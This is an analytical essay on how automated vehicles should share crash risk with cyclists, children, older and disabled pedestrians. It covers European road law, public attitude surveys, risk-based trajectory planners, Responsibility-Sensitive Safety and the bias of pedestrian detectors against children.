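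Bonnefon and colleagues deny that such programming would mean valuing cyclists' safety more highly, and describe it as correcting inequalities that result partly from how people drive now. That reply works well when the extra room also reduces total injuries, because then nobody has to give cyclists' injuries more weight. It works less well for the exchange of six injuries for eight, which only makes sense if preventing a cyclist's injury counts for more. Even then, the extra weight depends on the high risk, not on who the person is. Someone who cycles to work on Monday and drives on Tuesday gets the extra protection only on Monday. This is close to Parfit's view, but applied to danger on the road instead of to whole lives.

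Some of the group's other examples need no such weighting. A car designed only to minimise total harm would also leave more room for young children, who are less predictable, for blind people, who may not hear a quiet electric car, and for crowds, where one person can hide another.

*The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles* (Santoni De Sio, 2021) lists "road justice" and road safety as separate themes. The distinction is useful in the invented city, where the setting with the fewest injuries is also the only one that makes cycling more dangerous than it was.

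### Does the German ethics code conflict with this?

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) drew up 20 rules for the federal transport ministry. Rule 2 requires "a positive balance of risks" compared with human driving. Taken alone, this rule would allow the setting that leaves cyclists little room, because total injuries fall from 40 to 25. The European recommendation is stricter on this point.

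The German rules are stricter about personal features. When an accident is unavoidable, Rule 9 bans any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist on the commission, explains in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* that a car may not be programmed to hit a man with a walking frame in order to spare a child, even if most drivers would.

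German drivers must already take more care around an 80-year-old than around most other adults. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013), the country's traffic regulations, requires them to slow down and be ready to brake around children, older people and those who need help, so that these people are in no danger. Drivers must also leave at least 1.5 metres when they overtake a pedestrian or cyclist in town, and 2 metres elsewhere.

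Automated vehicles must be able to obey the same traffic rules as drivers under the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), which parliament amended in 2021 to allow driverless operation. Under the same provision, a vehicle's accident-avoidance system may not weigh people by personal features when it cannot avoid endangering someone's life. The vehicle must therefore slow down for an 80-year-old at the kerb, but may not choose to hit that person because of their age.

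The two duties are compatible because they apply at different times. A car that slows down early makes a crash with anyone less likely, without choosing a victim. The ethics commission's rule 5 calls for this kind of defensive driving, with "as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users".

Giving someone more room is harder to justify than slowing down, because a car that moves half a metre away from an 80-year-old on its right moves half a metre closer to whoever is on its left. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving discusses a similar transfer of risk when it asks whether cars may be programmed to minimise the number of victims. It compares such programming to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest beforehand because nobody knows who will be harmed. The Commission argues that the programming could be justified in the same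 way if it reduced the risk to every road user "in equal measure".

Hardly any real setting would pass that test if "equal measure" meant an equal percentage. Even giving everyone the same room cuts cyclists' injuries by 20% and car occupants' by 50%. But the vaccination argument holds as long as everyone's risk falls, and giving cyclists extra room cuts their injuries by 50% and car occupants' by 10%. That argument is a better guide than the phrase "equal measure", and it fits the European conditions well.

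Giving a child's safety extra weight creates a conflict in the last moments before a crash. If the software planning a car's path still applies that weight once the car can no longer avoid hitting somebody, the car will steer towards an adult, which German law forbids. Developers could remove personal features from the calculation at that point, but they would have to define the point, and Bonnefon and colleagues concede that it may be hard to identify. Recommendation 6 treats whatever the car does in such a dilemma as acceptable by default, provided that the car followed the principles of risk distribution throughout and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma. Bonnefon and colleagues also warn that deliberately choosing to hit a particular person may be impermissible, but they do not explain how to keep weights that are legitimate a few seconds earlier from producing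 that choice.

### How the law already grades duties

On 29 January 2022, Britain made graded duties explicit by adding a hierarchy of road users to The Highway Code. Under rule H1, people in charge of vehicles that can do the most harm have the greatest responsibility to reduce the danger to others. Lorry drivers therefore owe the most care, but cyclists and horse riders also owe care to pedestrians. Under rule H2, drivers turning into a road should give way to pedestrians waiting to cross it. Because the rule uses "should" rather than "must", breaking it is not in itself an offence, but a court can consider the breach when deciding liability.

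The hierarchy ranks road users by how likely they are to get hurt, as Goodin might, but assigns responsibility by how much harm a vehicle can do, as Fletcher might. On the road, the people most likely to get hurt are usually also those who can do the least harm, since heavy vehicles protect the people inside them. Elsewhere, the more vulnerable party can also be the one able to do more harm. A small firm's software agent might be able to do a lot of damage to a large bank, even though the firm is less able to absorb a loss.

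Austrian traffic law adjusts the duty of care to the other person's abilities. According to the legal database JUSLINE, road users may generally trust others to obey the rules, except children, people who carry a white stick, people with an obvious physical impairment, and anyone whose behaviour shows that they cannot understand the danger. Drivers must slow down for these people and be ready to brake.

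Dutch and French law also give more vulnerable road users extra protection when deciding who pays after a crash. Under Article 185 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act, the owner of a motor vehicle is liable for injuries to a pedestrian or cyclist unless the crash was due to circumstances beyond the driver's control, an exception courts interpret narrowly. If the victim was partly to blame, Dutch courts still award full compensation to a child under 14 and at least half to anyone older, unless the victim acted intentionally or with recklessness close to intent. France's 1985 law on traffic accidents, known as the *loi Badinter*, compensates injured pedestrians and cyclists in full unless their own inexcusable fault was the only cause of the crash. Victims who are under 16, over 70 or severely disabled are compensated even then, unless they deliberately sought the injury.

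Suppose a driver hits a cyclist who rode through a red light. The cyclist suffers €40,000 of harm and is 70% to blame. If each side paid for its share of the fault, the cyclist would receive €12,000. In the Netherlands, an adult cyclist would receive at least €20,000 and a 12-year-old the full €40,000, assuming the driver could have avoided the crash. In France, both would probably receive the full amount.

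Liability slows cars only if it changes how they are driven, and human drivers have less reason to change because their insurers pay most of the bill. It might influence automated vehicles more, because the company that sets the speed of thousands of cars could also have to pay for the injuries they cause. Bonnefon and colleagues suggest that no-fault compensation could work for automated vehicles too, which would spare victims from proving what went wrong in the software.

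### How people want risk shared

The best-known survey of public attitudes, the Moral Machine experiment (Awad and colleagues, 2018), collected almost 40 million decisions from online volunteers around the world about whom an automated car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Participants strongly preferred to save more people over fewer and the young over the old, so the German ban on using age conflicts with a widespread intuition. They also tended to spare people who were crossing legally. But the volunteers were not a representative sample, and the experiment provides little evidence about margin because participants knew exactly who would die in each case.

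People may also make an exception for themselves. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 study by Liu and Liu, which found that participants favoured cars that protect their occupants whatever the consequences. Such a car would not accept any of the eight extra injuries in the invented city.

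Questions about ordinary driving seem to produce more generous answers. In a representative German survey published in 2024, Krügel and Uhl asked participants to choose how an automated car should position itself in everyday traffic. Participants were willing to accept some risk themselves to benefit other road users. This study is the most relevant of these to extra margin because it concerns small risks that a car can shift, rather than certain deaths. However, it measures only what people say they would accept, and participants faced no actual risk when they answered.

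Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 experts about a more routine conflict, in which an automated car taking a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The opposite lane is empty, but solid double lines forbid crossing into it. The experts consistently put safety first and were more flexible about the traffic rule. That supports delaying the passenger to keep the cyclist safe, but the scenario did not involve dividing an unavoidable risk.

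### Personal responsibility

Critics might accept extra care for a six-year-old but not for an adult who crosses while looking at a phone. They might argue that careful people shouldn't have to take on risk or delay for someone who could easily have been careful too. The Highway Code partly supports this objection, since its hierarchy leaves everyone responsible for their own safety and that of others.

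The objection is strongest after someone has made a mistake, but a safety margin has to be set before that happens. A car approaching a pedestrian at the kerb usually cannot predict whether that person will step out, let alone judge whether they would be at fault. If it slows down only for people it judges deserving, it will sometimes misjudge a child or someone whose poor eyesight is not obvious. Even when a pedestrian is at fault for glancing at a phone, death is far too severe a penalty.

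Courts can consider fault after a crash, when they have time to establish the facts. Dutch law, for example, reduces a careless adult's compensation but not a child's. Letting a car consider fault during a crash would be much riskier. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, point out that Germany's autonomous driving act does not define personal features. It is therefore unclear whether a car that must hit one of two people could take into account that one of them was crossing illegally.

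People who deliberately exploit cautious vehicles are a more serious problem, because they could make the margin much more burdensome to maintain. That is partly a practical concern, and it does not show that a distracted pedestrian deserves less room.

### Paternalism

Paternalism means restricting people's choices for their own good. A car that slows down near a cyclist restricts its passengers for the cyclist's good, so the usual complaint about paternalism does not apply. Passengers have no general right to save time by endangering others.

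The complaint is stronger when a machine restricts the person it is protecting. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving gives the example of a care robot, which may lay out a patient's medicine, but forcing the patient to take it would remove their right to decide. A software agent could make a similar mistake if it refused or delayed a purchase from an older seller because it assumed the seller could not understand the price. Treating every 70-year-old as incapable would insult most of them and could shut them out of deals they want.

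A margin of extra care is easier to defend when it changes what the stronger party does and leaves the weaker party's options open. Under Recommendation 5, for example, vehicles should adapt to vulnerable people on the road, rather than the other way around. A software agent could likewise explain an offer more clearly, allow more time or let the seller cancel, while leaving the seller free to accept a low price for a quick sale.

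## How can an automated vehicle build extra margin into its driving?

An automated vehicle can plan its path by generating many candidates, scoring each one and following the best for a fraction of a second before starting again. To give a cyclist extra room, it must score a path that passes 50 cm away worse than one that passes 1.5 metres away or stays behind the cyclist.

Software that looks only for danger to the car may not give a cyclist extra margin, because a cyclist can do little harm to a car. *Predictive Risk Analysis and Safe Trajectory Planning for Intelligent and Connected Vehicles* (Han, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives every nearby vehicle and pedestrian a "risk field" and chooses the car's speed according to the strongest risk along its path. Part of the field grows with the object's mass, so that part is much stronger around a lorry than around a child moving at the same speed.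 This makes sense for protecting the car's passengers, but mass is a poor guide to whom the car could hurt. In a road test, the car slowed slightly beside a large lorry. In a simulation, it overtook pedestrians walking slowly at the roadside.

### Estimating the risk to each person

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that estimates the risk to everyone nearby, with the aim of following the European expert group's recommendations. At every time step, the software goes through four stages:

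1. It generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each one poses to each road user.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity. Paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk go into a lower level.
3. It calculates a cost for every path in the highest level that still contains any.
4. It drives the cheapest path for one time step, then plans again.

Risk is again the probability of a collision times the harm it would cause. To estimate that probability, the software uses a neural network to predict each road user's most likely movement, with a bell-shaped spread of other possible positions around it. It then calculates the chance that the car will overlap with each road user at each moment. This covers uncertainty about where people will go, but not other errors, such as a camera missing a cyclist.

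The harm to road user A in a collision with road user B depends mainly on how abruptly A's speed changes:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. An S-shaped curve converts this change into a harm H between 0 and 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The constants come from US crash records, and c_area depends on where the impact occurs. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted one curve for people inside vehicles and another for people without a protective shell. Both curves measure harm as the chance of at least a serious injury.

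Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 40 km/h hits a cyclist riding in the same direction at 20 km/h, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg. The cyclist's speed changes by about 19 km/h and the car's by about 1 km/h. If the car instead hits an identical car head-on, with both travelling at 40 km/h, each car's speed changes by 40 km/h. The formula therefore assigns nearly all the harm in the first crash to the cyclist, even before the separate curve for unprotected people is applied.

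The model excludes age, gender and quality of life by design. This complies with the German ban on weighing people by personal features in an unavoidable crash, but it also means the model treats a 75-year-old at the kerb as an average pedestrian. A car with this planner would need a separate rule to slow down for children and older people, as German traffic law requires.

Each path also needs a single risk figure for each person. Geisslinger and colleagues multiply the probability of a collision by its harm at each moment along the path and use the highest result, because adding up the moments would count the same possible collision many times. The drawback is that a path that keeps the vehicle beside a cyclist for three seconds can get the same score as one that does so for one second.

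### Choosing between close and wide

The car may take a path above the maximum acceptable risk only if no valid path is available, and the planner then ignores comfort and travel time and minimises risk. The limit has to be above zero, because otherwise the car could hardly move in traffic, but Geisslinger and colleagues do not propose a figure.

Among the valid paths, the planner adds costs for comfort and slow progress to this cost for risk:

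J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

The weights w determine how much each term counts. J_B is the average risk across all road users, and minimising it is the same as minimising total risk when the number of road users is fixed. The equality term, J_E, is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users. The maximin term, J_M, is the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1. J_R is a discount for responsibility.

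Suppose the car comes up behind a cyclist while another car approaches in the opposite lane. The risks below are invented and far too high for a real overtake, but they show how the terms can lead to different choices.

| | Passing close | Passing wide |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the cyclist | 0.0060 | 0.0012 |
| Risk to the oncoming car | 0.0001 | 0.0030 |
| Risk to the automated car | 0.0001 | 0.0030 |
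| Average risk | 0.0021 | 0.0024 |
| Average difference in risk | 0.0039 | 0.0012 |

A planner that minimises only total risk passes close to the cyclist, who then bears nearly all of that risk. Adding the equality term with equal weight makes the planner pass wide, because the combined score it minimises is 0.0036 for passing wide and 0.0060 for passing close. A maximum acceptable risk of 0.002 rules out both ways of passing, so the car has to wait behind the cyclist, provided that waiting keeps everyone below the limit.

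The cap protects the cyclist best in this example because no benefit to the people in the cars can make up for exceeding it. It also doesn't require deciding how much a cyclist's injury should count relative to a driver's. But it has no effect below the limit, so with a cap of 0.007, the weights alone would have determined the decision.

The equality term can favor a path that raises one person's risk and helps nobody. Suppose a third path leaves both cars at 0.0030, as passing wide does, but raises the cyclist's risk from 0.0012 to 0.0030. Everyone then has the same risk, so the equality cost falls to zero and the combined cost falls from 0.0036 to 0.0030. Parfit called this the levelling-down objection, and it was one reason he favored giving priority to the worse off rather than valuing equality for its own sake. In this example, the planner chooses passing wide over the third path only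 if equality has less than half the weight of total risk.

Maximin can also produce odd results because it ignores probability. Suppose a head-on crash would cause harm of 0.6. The risks in the table then imply that the chance of a crash is 1 in 200 when passing wide and 1 in 6,000 when passing close, but the maximin term is the same for both. The maximin term can also outweigh the others, even when all the weights are equal. If γ is 1, reducing the worst harm from 0.60 to 0.59 lowers the term by 0.01, which is 30 times the difference in average risk between the two paths. A higher γ shrinks the term.

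### Discounting the risk of people at fault

The responsibility term makes some people's risk count for less:

J_R = (1/n) Σ r_i R_i

where n is the number of road users, R_i is each one's risk and r_i is a discount between 0 and 1. The preprint omits the division by n, but without it a large discount would reward the planner for endangering someone, which Geisslinger and colleagues say it should never seek to do.

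The cost function slightly discounts the risk to drivers of motor vehicles because their vehicles' mass brings more risk into traffic. This discount is the only part of the function that deliberately favours people outside cars beyond what the harm curves already do. In the overtaking example, a discount of 0.2 for both cars is just enough to make passing wide the better choice even if only total risk counts.

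The software also gives less weight to risks faced by people who break traffic rules, which can work against pedestrians and cyclists. To detect a violation, it calculates a *reachable set*, meaning all the positions a road user could reach in a given time, here without breaking a traffic rule. If a possible collision lies inside the set, the person is not at fault, but if it lies outside and is still physically possible, the person must have broken a rule. A driver who could rear-end the car in front also counts as responsible, because that driver has more ways to avoid the crash.

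Suppose the cyclist in the example has broken a rule and gets a discount of 0.3, while the cars get none. Passing close then looks much better, with a discounted total of 0.0044 against 0.0068. Geisslinger and colleagues hope that such discounts will discourage people who know that automated cars will stop from stepping in front of them. But a six-year-old who runs into the road leaves the legal reachable set just as an adult would, and the planner has no information about age, so it would discount the child's risk too. Austrian and Dutch law, by contrast, make allowances for children.

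Geisslinger and colleagues want society to settle the weights and also suggest giving users some choice. User choice seems risky here, because passengers could pick weights that favour themselves, and the cyclist would have no say.

### Results in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of recorded and hand-made traffic situations. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. Because most risks were close to zero, they looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. Vulnerable road users faced much lower risks with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, while the car's own risk was similar.

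The simulated crashes were less encouraging. Geisslinger and colleagues found that the total harm to other road users was about the same with the ethical planner as with the selfish one. They attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. Both explanations are plausible, but the crashes are a more independent test than the risk estimates, because a planner designed to minimise a risk estimate will do well on that estimate.

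Geisslinger and colleagues set all the weights in the test equal, an arbitrary choice. They left out the responsibility term because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car. When TUM (2023) announced the work's journal publication, the software had run only in simulation, and the university planned to test it on the road in its research vehicle EDGAR.

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the same harm formula and the total-risk, equality and maximin terms, but had the software learn to drive by trial and error. It earns rewards for speed, progress and a smooth ride, and training tries to keep its expected risk cost below a fixed limit. They then tested it in 75 recorded American traffic scenarios that it had not seen in training. These are the average risks under the strictest limit:

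| What the software learned to limit | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's risk | 0.071 | 0.029 |
| Only the car's own risk | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| No risk cost | 0.398 | 0.082 |

Most of the improvement came from considering risk at all. Even a car that learned to protect only itself posed a quarter as much risk to others as one that ignored risk, probably because hitting people usually endangers the car too. Considering everyone's risk helped further, but results varied a lot within each group, and under the loosest limit the self-protecting car faced less risk itself than the car that considered everyone.

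In one scenario, the car followed a cyclist on a two-lane road with dense oncoming traffic. The software without a risk cost tried to squeeze past, while the version whose risk cost covered everyone stayed behind, even though that cost gave cyclists no extra weight. In training, however, a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist carried a larger penalty than one with a vehicle (15 points instead of 10).

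Real traffic would be harder, because Li and Okhrin assumed perfect perception and calculated the risk to pedestrians and cyclists from those road users' actual future paths, with some random noise added. Their limit is also weaker than a cap on each manoeuvre because it applies to the expected risk over a whole drive. A drive can therefore include a dangerous pass and still meet the limit if the rest of it is low-risk.

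### Risk from the other person's perspective

A cyclist about to be overtaken does not know the car's plan and may not know the car is there. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, argue that the risk of a collision can therefore depend on whose perspective the planner takes. In their example, a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in. The manoeuvre may look safe from the overtaking car, which has a full view, but alarming to the driver who did not see it coming.

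Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise the 2022 planner for ignoring differences in what people know and in how badly a crash would hurt them. The criticism about knowledge is fair, but the one about harm seems overstated, since the harm formula of Geisslinger and colleagues already estimates very different harms for a cyclist and a car in the same crash.

The newer planner estimates the risk to the automated car and, separately, the risk to each other road user given how uncertain that person is about the car's next move. It can then minimise the car's own risk (egoistic), everyone else's (altruistic) or the average of the two (collective):

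J_collective = (J_egoistic + J_altruistic) / 2

The researchers ran it in 683 CommonRoad scenarios, 547 of them T-junctions and the rest merges and motorway traffic. Compared with egoistic planning, collective planning lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3% and raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7%. Altruistic planning had the worst overall result because it put the car at much greater risk without consistently making others much safer than collective planning did.

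At one T-junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car let the vehicle pass. The collective car did not always drive more cautiously. In a merge, it accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers were fairly sure what it would do. When they were less certain, it slowed down and joined behind them.

Collective planning still minimises total risk, with no equality term or cap. With the risks in the overtaking example, it would have the car pass the cyclist closely. But those figures are based on the cyclist having as much information as the car. If being unaware of the car raised the cyclist's risk by 25% on both paths, passing wide would become slightly better. Accounting for what others don't know is probably the study's most useful idea for vulnerable road users, since cyclists cannot easily see behind them and blind pedestrians cannot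 see the car at all.

The study does not test this. The scenes it shows contain only vehicles, which follow fixed paths and do not react to the automated car. Tolksdorf and colleagues also set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand to low, moderate or high, because models that predict it are still at an early stage.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed at Mobileye, a driver assistance and self-driving technology company. RSS sets rules that a car must always follow so that it never causes a crash, rather than scoring paths by risk. Any driving within those rules is allowed.

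The best-known rule sets the minimum distance to a vehicle in front:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles and ρ is the response time. The rule assumes that the rear car accelerates at rate a until it responds and then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front vehicle brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. Once the gap becomes too short, the rear car has the response time to react and must then brake until the gap is safe again.

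When an automated car and the car in front are both travelling at 50 km/h, the automated car needs a gap of about 23 m. This assumes that it accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the car in front brakes at 8 m/s². At 30 km/h, it needs 11 m.

The size of the margin depends on these assumptions. A higher value of B assumes that the vehicle in front may brake harder, which lengthens the gap. If B were infinite, the car would have to treat every moving vehicle ahead as if it could stop instantly, and traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to choose the values. But the formula does not account for how badly a collision would hurt someone, so a motorcyclist and a lorry that travel and brake in the same way get the same gap.

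For pedestrians, the rules depend on who has priority. On a residential street, pedestrians have priority over cars. If a pedestrian is standing in the road, a car must be able to stop before it comes within 50 cm of them. If a pedestrian is running at 10 km/h, a car must not enter their path less than 15 m ahead of them. However, the response time and braking rate that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use seem to give only about 5 m.

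At a crossing where the pedestrian has a red light, the car may assume the pedestrian will stay on the pavement, and can drive past at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out while the car can still stop, it must stop. If the car can't stop in time, it is not responsible for the crash.

That last rule conflicts with the Safe System approach, which expects such mistakes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that no collisions can occur if everyone follows the RSS rules, but young children do not. A car can therefore comply fully and still hit a child at 50 km/h. RSS also requires a car to avoid a crash caused by someone else if it can do so without causing another. But the rule for the crossing lets the car approach too fast to have enough time and space to avoid the child.

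### Driving past a blocked view

The problem is worse when the car cannot see the child. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let a car assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle will not jump out. They reason that planning for the worst case behind every obstacle would make normal driving impossible.

*On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (Graubohm, Salem and colleagues, 2023) finds later Mobileye guidance contradictory on this point. The guidance rejects the assumption that someone might sprint out, because a car would then have to drive below 1 metre per second even when passing 5 m from parked cars. But it clears the car of responsibility only if the car's average speed is lower than the pedestrian's between the pedestrian's appearance and the crash. To meet that condition, a car might have to drive below 10 km/h before anyone appears.

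Graubohm and colleagues calculated how slowly a car would have to drive if it assumed that someone was behind every large enough obstacle. Its speed must stay below

v = √(t²a² + 2as) − ta

where s is the distance to the point where the person could step out, t is the reaction time and a is the braking rate. This is the ordinary stopping-distance formula solved for speed. With a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 6.5 metres per second squared, the car may do 39 km/h at 20 m from that point, 24 km/h at 10 m and 14 km/h at 5 m. The limit ends once the person could no longer get in front of the car in time.

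One simulation used a narrow street with a 30 km/h limit, where oncoming traffic forced the car to pass only 32.5 cm from three parked motorhomes. The example assumptions included a pedestrian walking at 1.6 metres per second, while the extreme assumptions combined a slow reaction, black ice and people sprinting into the road.

| | No slowing for hidden people | Example assumptions | Extreme assumptions |
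|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed past the motorhomes | 30 km/h | 10 km/h | 2 km/h |
| Time for the whole stretch | 16.8 s | 29.1 s | 76.0 s |

Even with the moderate assumptions, the car almost stopped at each motorhome, and Graubohm and colleagues concluded that such uncomfortable driving is not a suitable solution. They deliberately chose a difficult case, though. A roof-mounted sensor could see over the bonnet of a small parked car, but not over a motorhome. Sensors at the car's front corners also help because they can see round an obstacle earlier than sensors on the roof or behind the windscreen.

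A car can avoid much of the slowing by leaving more space to the side. With the example assumptions, a car at 30 km/h needs 13.7 m to stop and would cover that distance in 1.6 seconds without braking. A pedestrian walks 2.6 m in that time. If the car passes at least that far from parked vehicles, any walking pedestrian who could reach its path would appear early enough for it to stop, so it need not slow down in advance. For a child running at 10 km/h, the distance rises to about 4.6 m, which few city streets can provide. Removing parking spaces near places where children cross would often be more practical.

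Regulators gave developers little guidance on which assumptions to use. According to Graubohm and colleagues, the EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require "risk minimising behaviour" around hidden pedestrians without defining it. The rules also require a car to slow by at least 20 km/h before it hits someone who steps out from behind an obstacle, which is sometimes physically impossible. The prescribed tests use pedestrians moving at 5 km/h, half as fast as a young child can run, and do not include a child emerging from a hidden spot. Graubohm and colleagues argue that the public, rather than developers alone, should decide which of these crashes a car need not be able to avoid.

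### Preventing crashes or making them milder

A planner can deliberately make crashes milder only if it measures severity. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* that a risk estimate that treats all collisions as equally severe is just an estimate of collision probability. Their method covers each vehicle with overlapping circles and assigns a severity to each pair of circles, so a blow to the driver's door can count for more than a bumper-to-bumper collision. In their example, severity depends on kinetic energy, so slowing down reduces the risk even when the collision is just as likely.

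Most of the methods above act on probability, or on a mixture of probability and severity:

| Method | Makes a crash less likely | Makes a crash milder |
|---|---|---|
| Passing wider at the same speed | Yes | Only if the extra time allows some braking |
| Total-risk term, equality term or risk cap | Possibly | Possibly, since either can reduce the risk |
| Maximin term | Not directly | Yes, for the worst possible crash |
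| RSS distance rule | Yes | Only if the car slows down to comply |
| Lower speed near a blocked view | Yes | Yes |

When risk is calculated as probability times harm, a low value for one can offset a high value for the other. Suppose the car has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a child at the kerb. Even if the collision were certain to cause serious injury, the risk would be only 0.001, half the cap in the overtaking example. The planner could therefore let the car pass the child at 50 km/h, whereas Tingvall and Haworth would allow no more than 30 km/h wherever cars can hit pedestrians.

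The maximin term comes closest to their reasoning because it ignores how unlikely the crash is. But it considers only the worst harm in the whole scene, so if two cars could crash head-on, the term may not change when a path reduces the harm to a cyclist. The planner also weighs it against other terms, so faster progress could outweigh it. A separate limit on impact speed would follow the Safe System approach more closely. The planner would reject any path on which the car could hit an unprotected person at more than 30 km/h, however unlikely that was, unless every alternative was worse.

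Lower speed also helps when the planner's assumptions are wrong. If a child runs out from behind a motorhome faster than the software assumed, a car that has slowed to 14 km/h may still hit the child. But on the pooled curve from Hussain and colleagues, the risk of death at that speed is about 1%, a fifth of the risk at 30 km/h.

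## Can a machine recognise who needs more room?

A car can give a child extra room only if its software detects the child, recognises that this is a child and predicts roughly where the child will go. Suppose the software detects 90% of children in time and recognises 80% of those as children. Then at most 72% of children get the extra room, and fewer if the software mispredicts their movement. The software only has to detect an adult for the car to leave the ordinary margin.

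### Which pedestrians detectors miss

A pedestrian detector draws a box around each person in a camera image, and its miss rate is the share of people it leaves out. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on images of 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The detectors more often missed people whose legs were parallel or whom the camera saw from the side. Both findings matter at the kerb, because people waiting to cross often stand with their legs together, and people crossing are side-on to the car. Hidden legs raised the miss rate more than a hidden head did. At one confidence setting, a hidden knee raised the miss rate by about 31 percentage points for a detector called MGAN, but by only about 7 for another, Cascade R-CNN.

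That test did not compare children with adults. Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, did so with eight detectors on four sets of street images, in which they labelled 19,524 adults and 591 children by hand. These are the miss rates from the revised version of their paper:

| | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight detectors | 24% | 44% |
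| Average by day | 19% | 41% |
| Average at night | 38% | 63% |
| Cascade R-CNN, day and night | 5% | 27% |

Every detector, including those best at finding adults, missed children more often than adults. The night figures are less certain because they are based on only 71 children.

The paper's revised results do not support the finding in its original title. The first version reported that detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians 7.5 percentage points more often than light-skinned ones. The revised version, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, found an average gap of 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant, and three of the eight detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often. Only one of the four datasets had skin-tone labels, and it included 789 dark-skinned pedestrians. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite an earlier study that found slightly lower precision for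 darker-skinned people in poor light, so a smaller disparity remains possible. The revised paper found almost no gender gap by day, but at night the detectors missed 37% of women and 33% of men.

Researchers have documented the age gap for longer. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that all 24 top-performing methods it tested missed children more often than adults. It suggested this happens because children are smaller, move in more varied ways, and appear in few training images, partly because they are at school when researchers film the streets.

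A detector can find a tall person from farther away than a short one. A six-year-old 1.15 m tall looks as tall in an image as a 1.75 m adult about 1.5 times as far away, so a detector that finds the adult at 40 m might find the child only at about 26 m. A car at 50 km/h needs 27.7 m to stop, so it would stop in time for the adult but hit the child at about 16 km/h. At 30 km/h, it would stop in time for both.

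The 44% miss rate comes from tests of publicly available research models on single images, so it does not mean that a car would fail to see 44% of children. An automated car takes many images a second and often has radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. But the extra images help less than they seem to, because a child half hidden by a parked car in one image will probably be half hidden in the next.

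### Reflective clothing at night

Pedestrians often wear reflective clothing to help drivers see them, but it may not help a machine. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) drove three ordinary cars at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road. They varied the street lighting and dressed the dummy in black, white, a reflective jacket, or reflective strips placed to make human movement easy to recognise. The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of trials, the Mazda in 88% and the Subaru in 2%.

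The Honda and the Mazda did not slow for the dummy with reflective strips, although both slowed somewhat for one in plain black when their high beams were on. These two cars could therefore give less protection to a pedestrian who has taken more care than most. The Subaru's result shows that the problem can be solved with equipment already on sale. Kidd and Spivey did not test a child-sized dummy.

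### Recognising age and disability

A car can detect a person without recognising that they need more time. For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers using canes, walkers and wheelchairs in a Montréal car park, then trained seven detectors to tell them apart. They scored the detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds the right people with few false alarms. The best detector overall scored 72 for people in self-propelled wheelchairs, 44 for pedestrians without an aid and 9 for people with canes.

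A cane is thin, and the detectors often confused cane users with people who had no aid. A car with this software would probably still detect the person but would give them no extra time to cross. The volunteers were graduate students rather than people who need these aids, and the camera stood on a 4 m pole, so results from a car among real users could be better or worse. The best-known driving datasets would not reveal the problem because they label all these people as pedestrians.

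Wheelchairs are easier to recognise, but their frames and propulsion vary a lot, and bags or the user's body can hide parts of them. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) found that software could identify types of wheelchair well in clear images but less well in heavily blurred ones.

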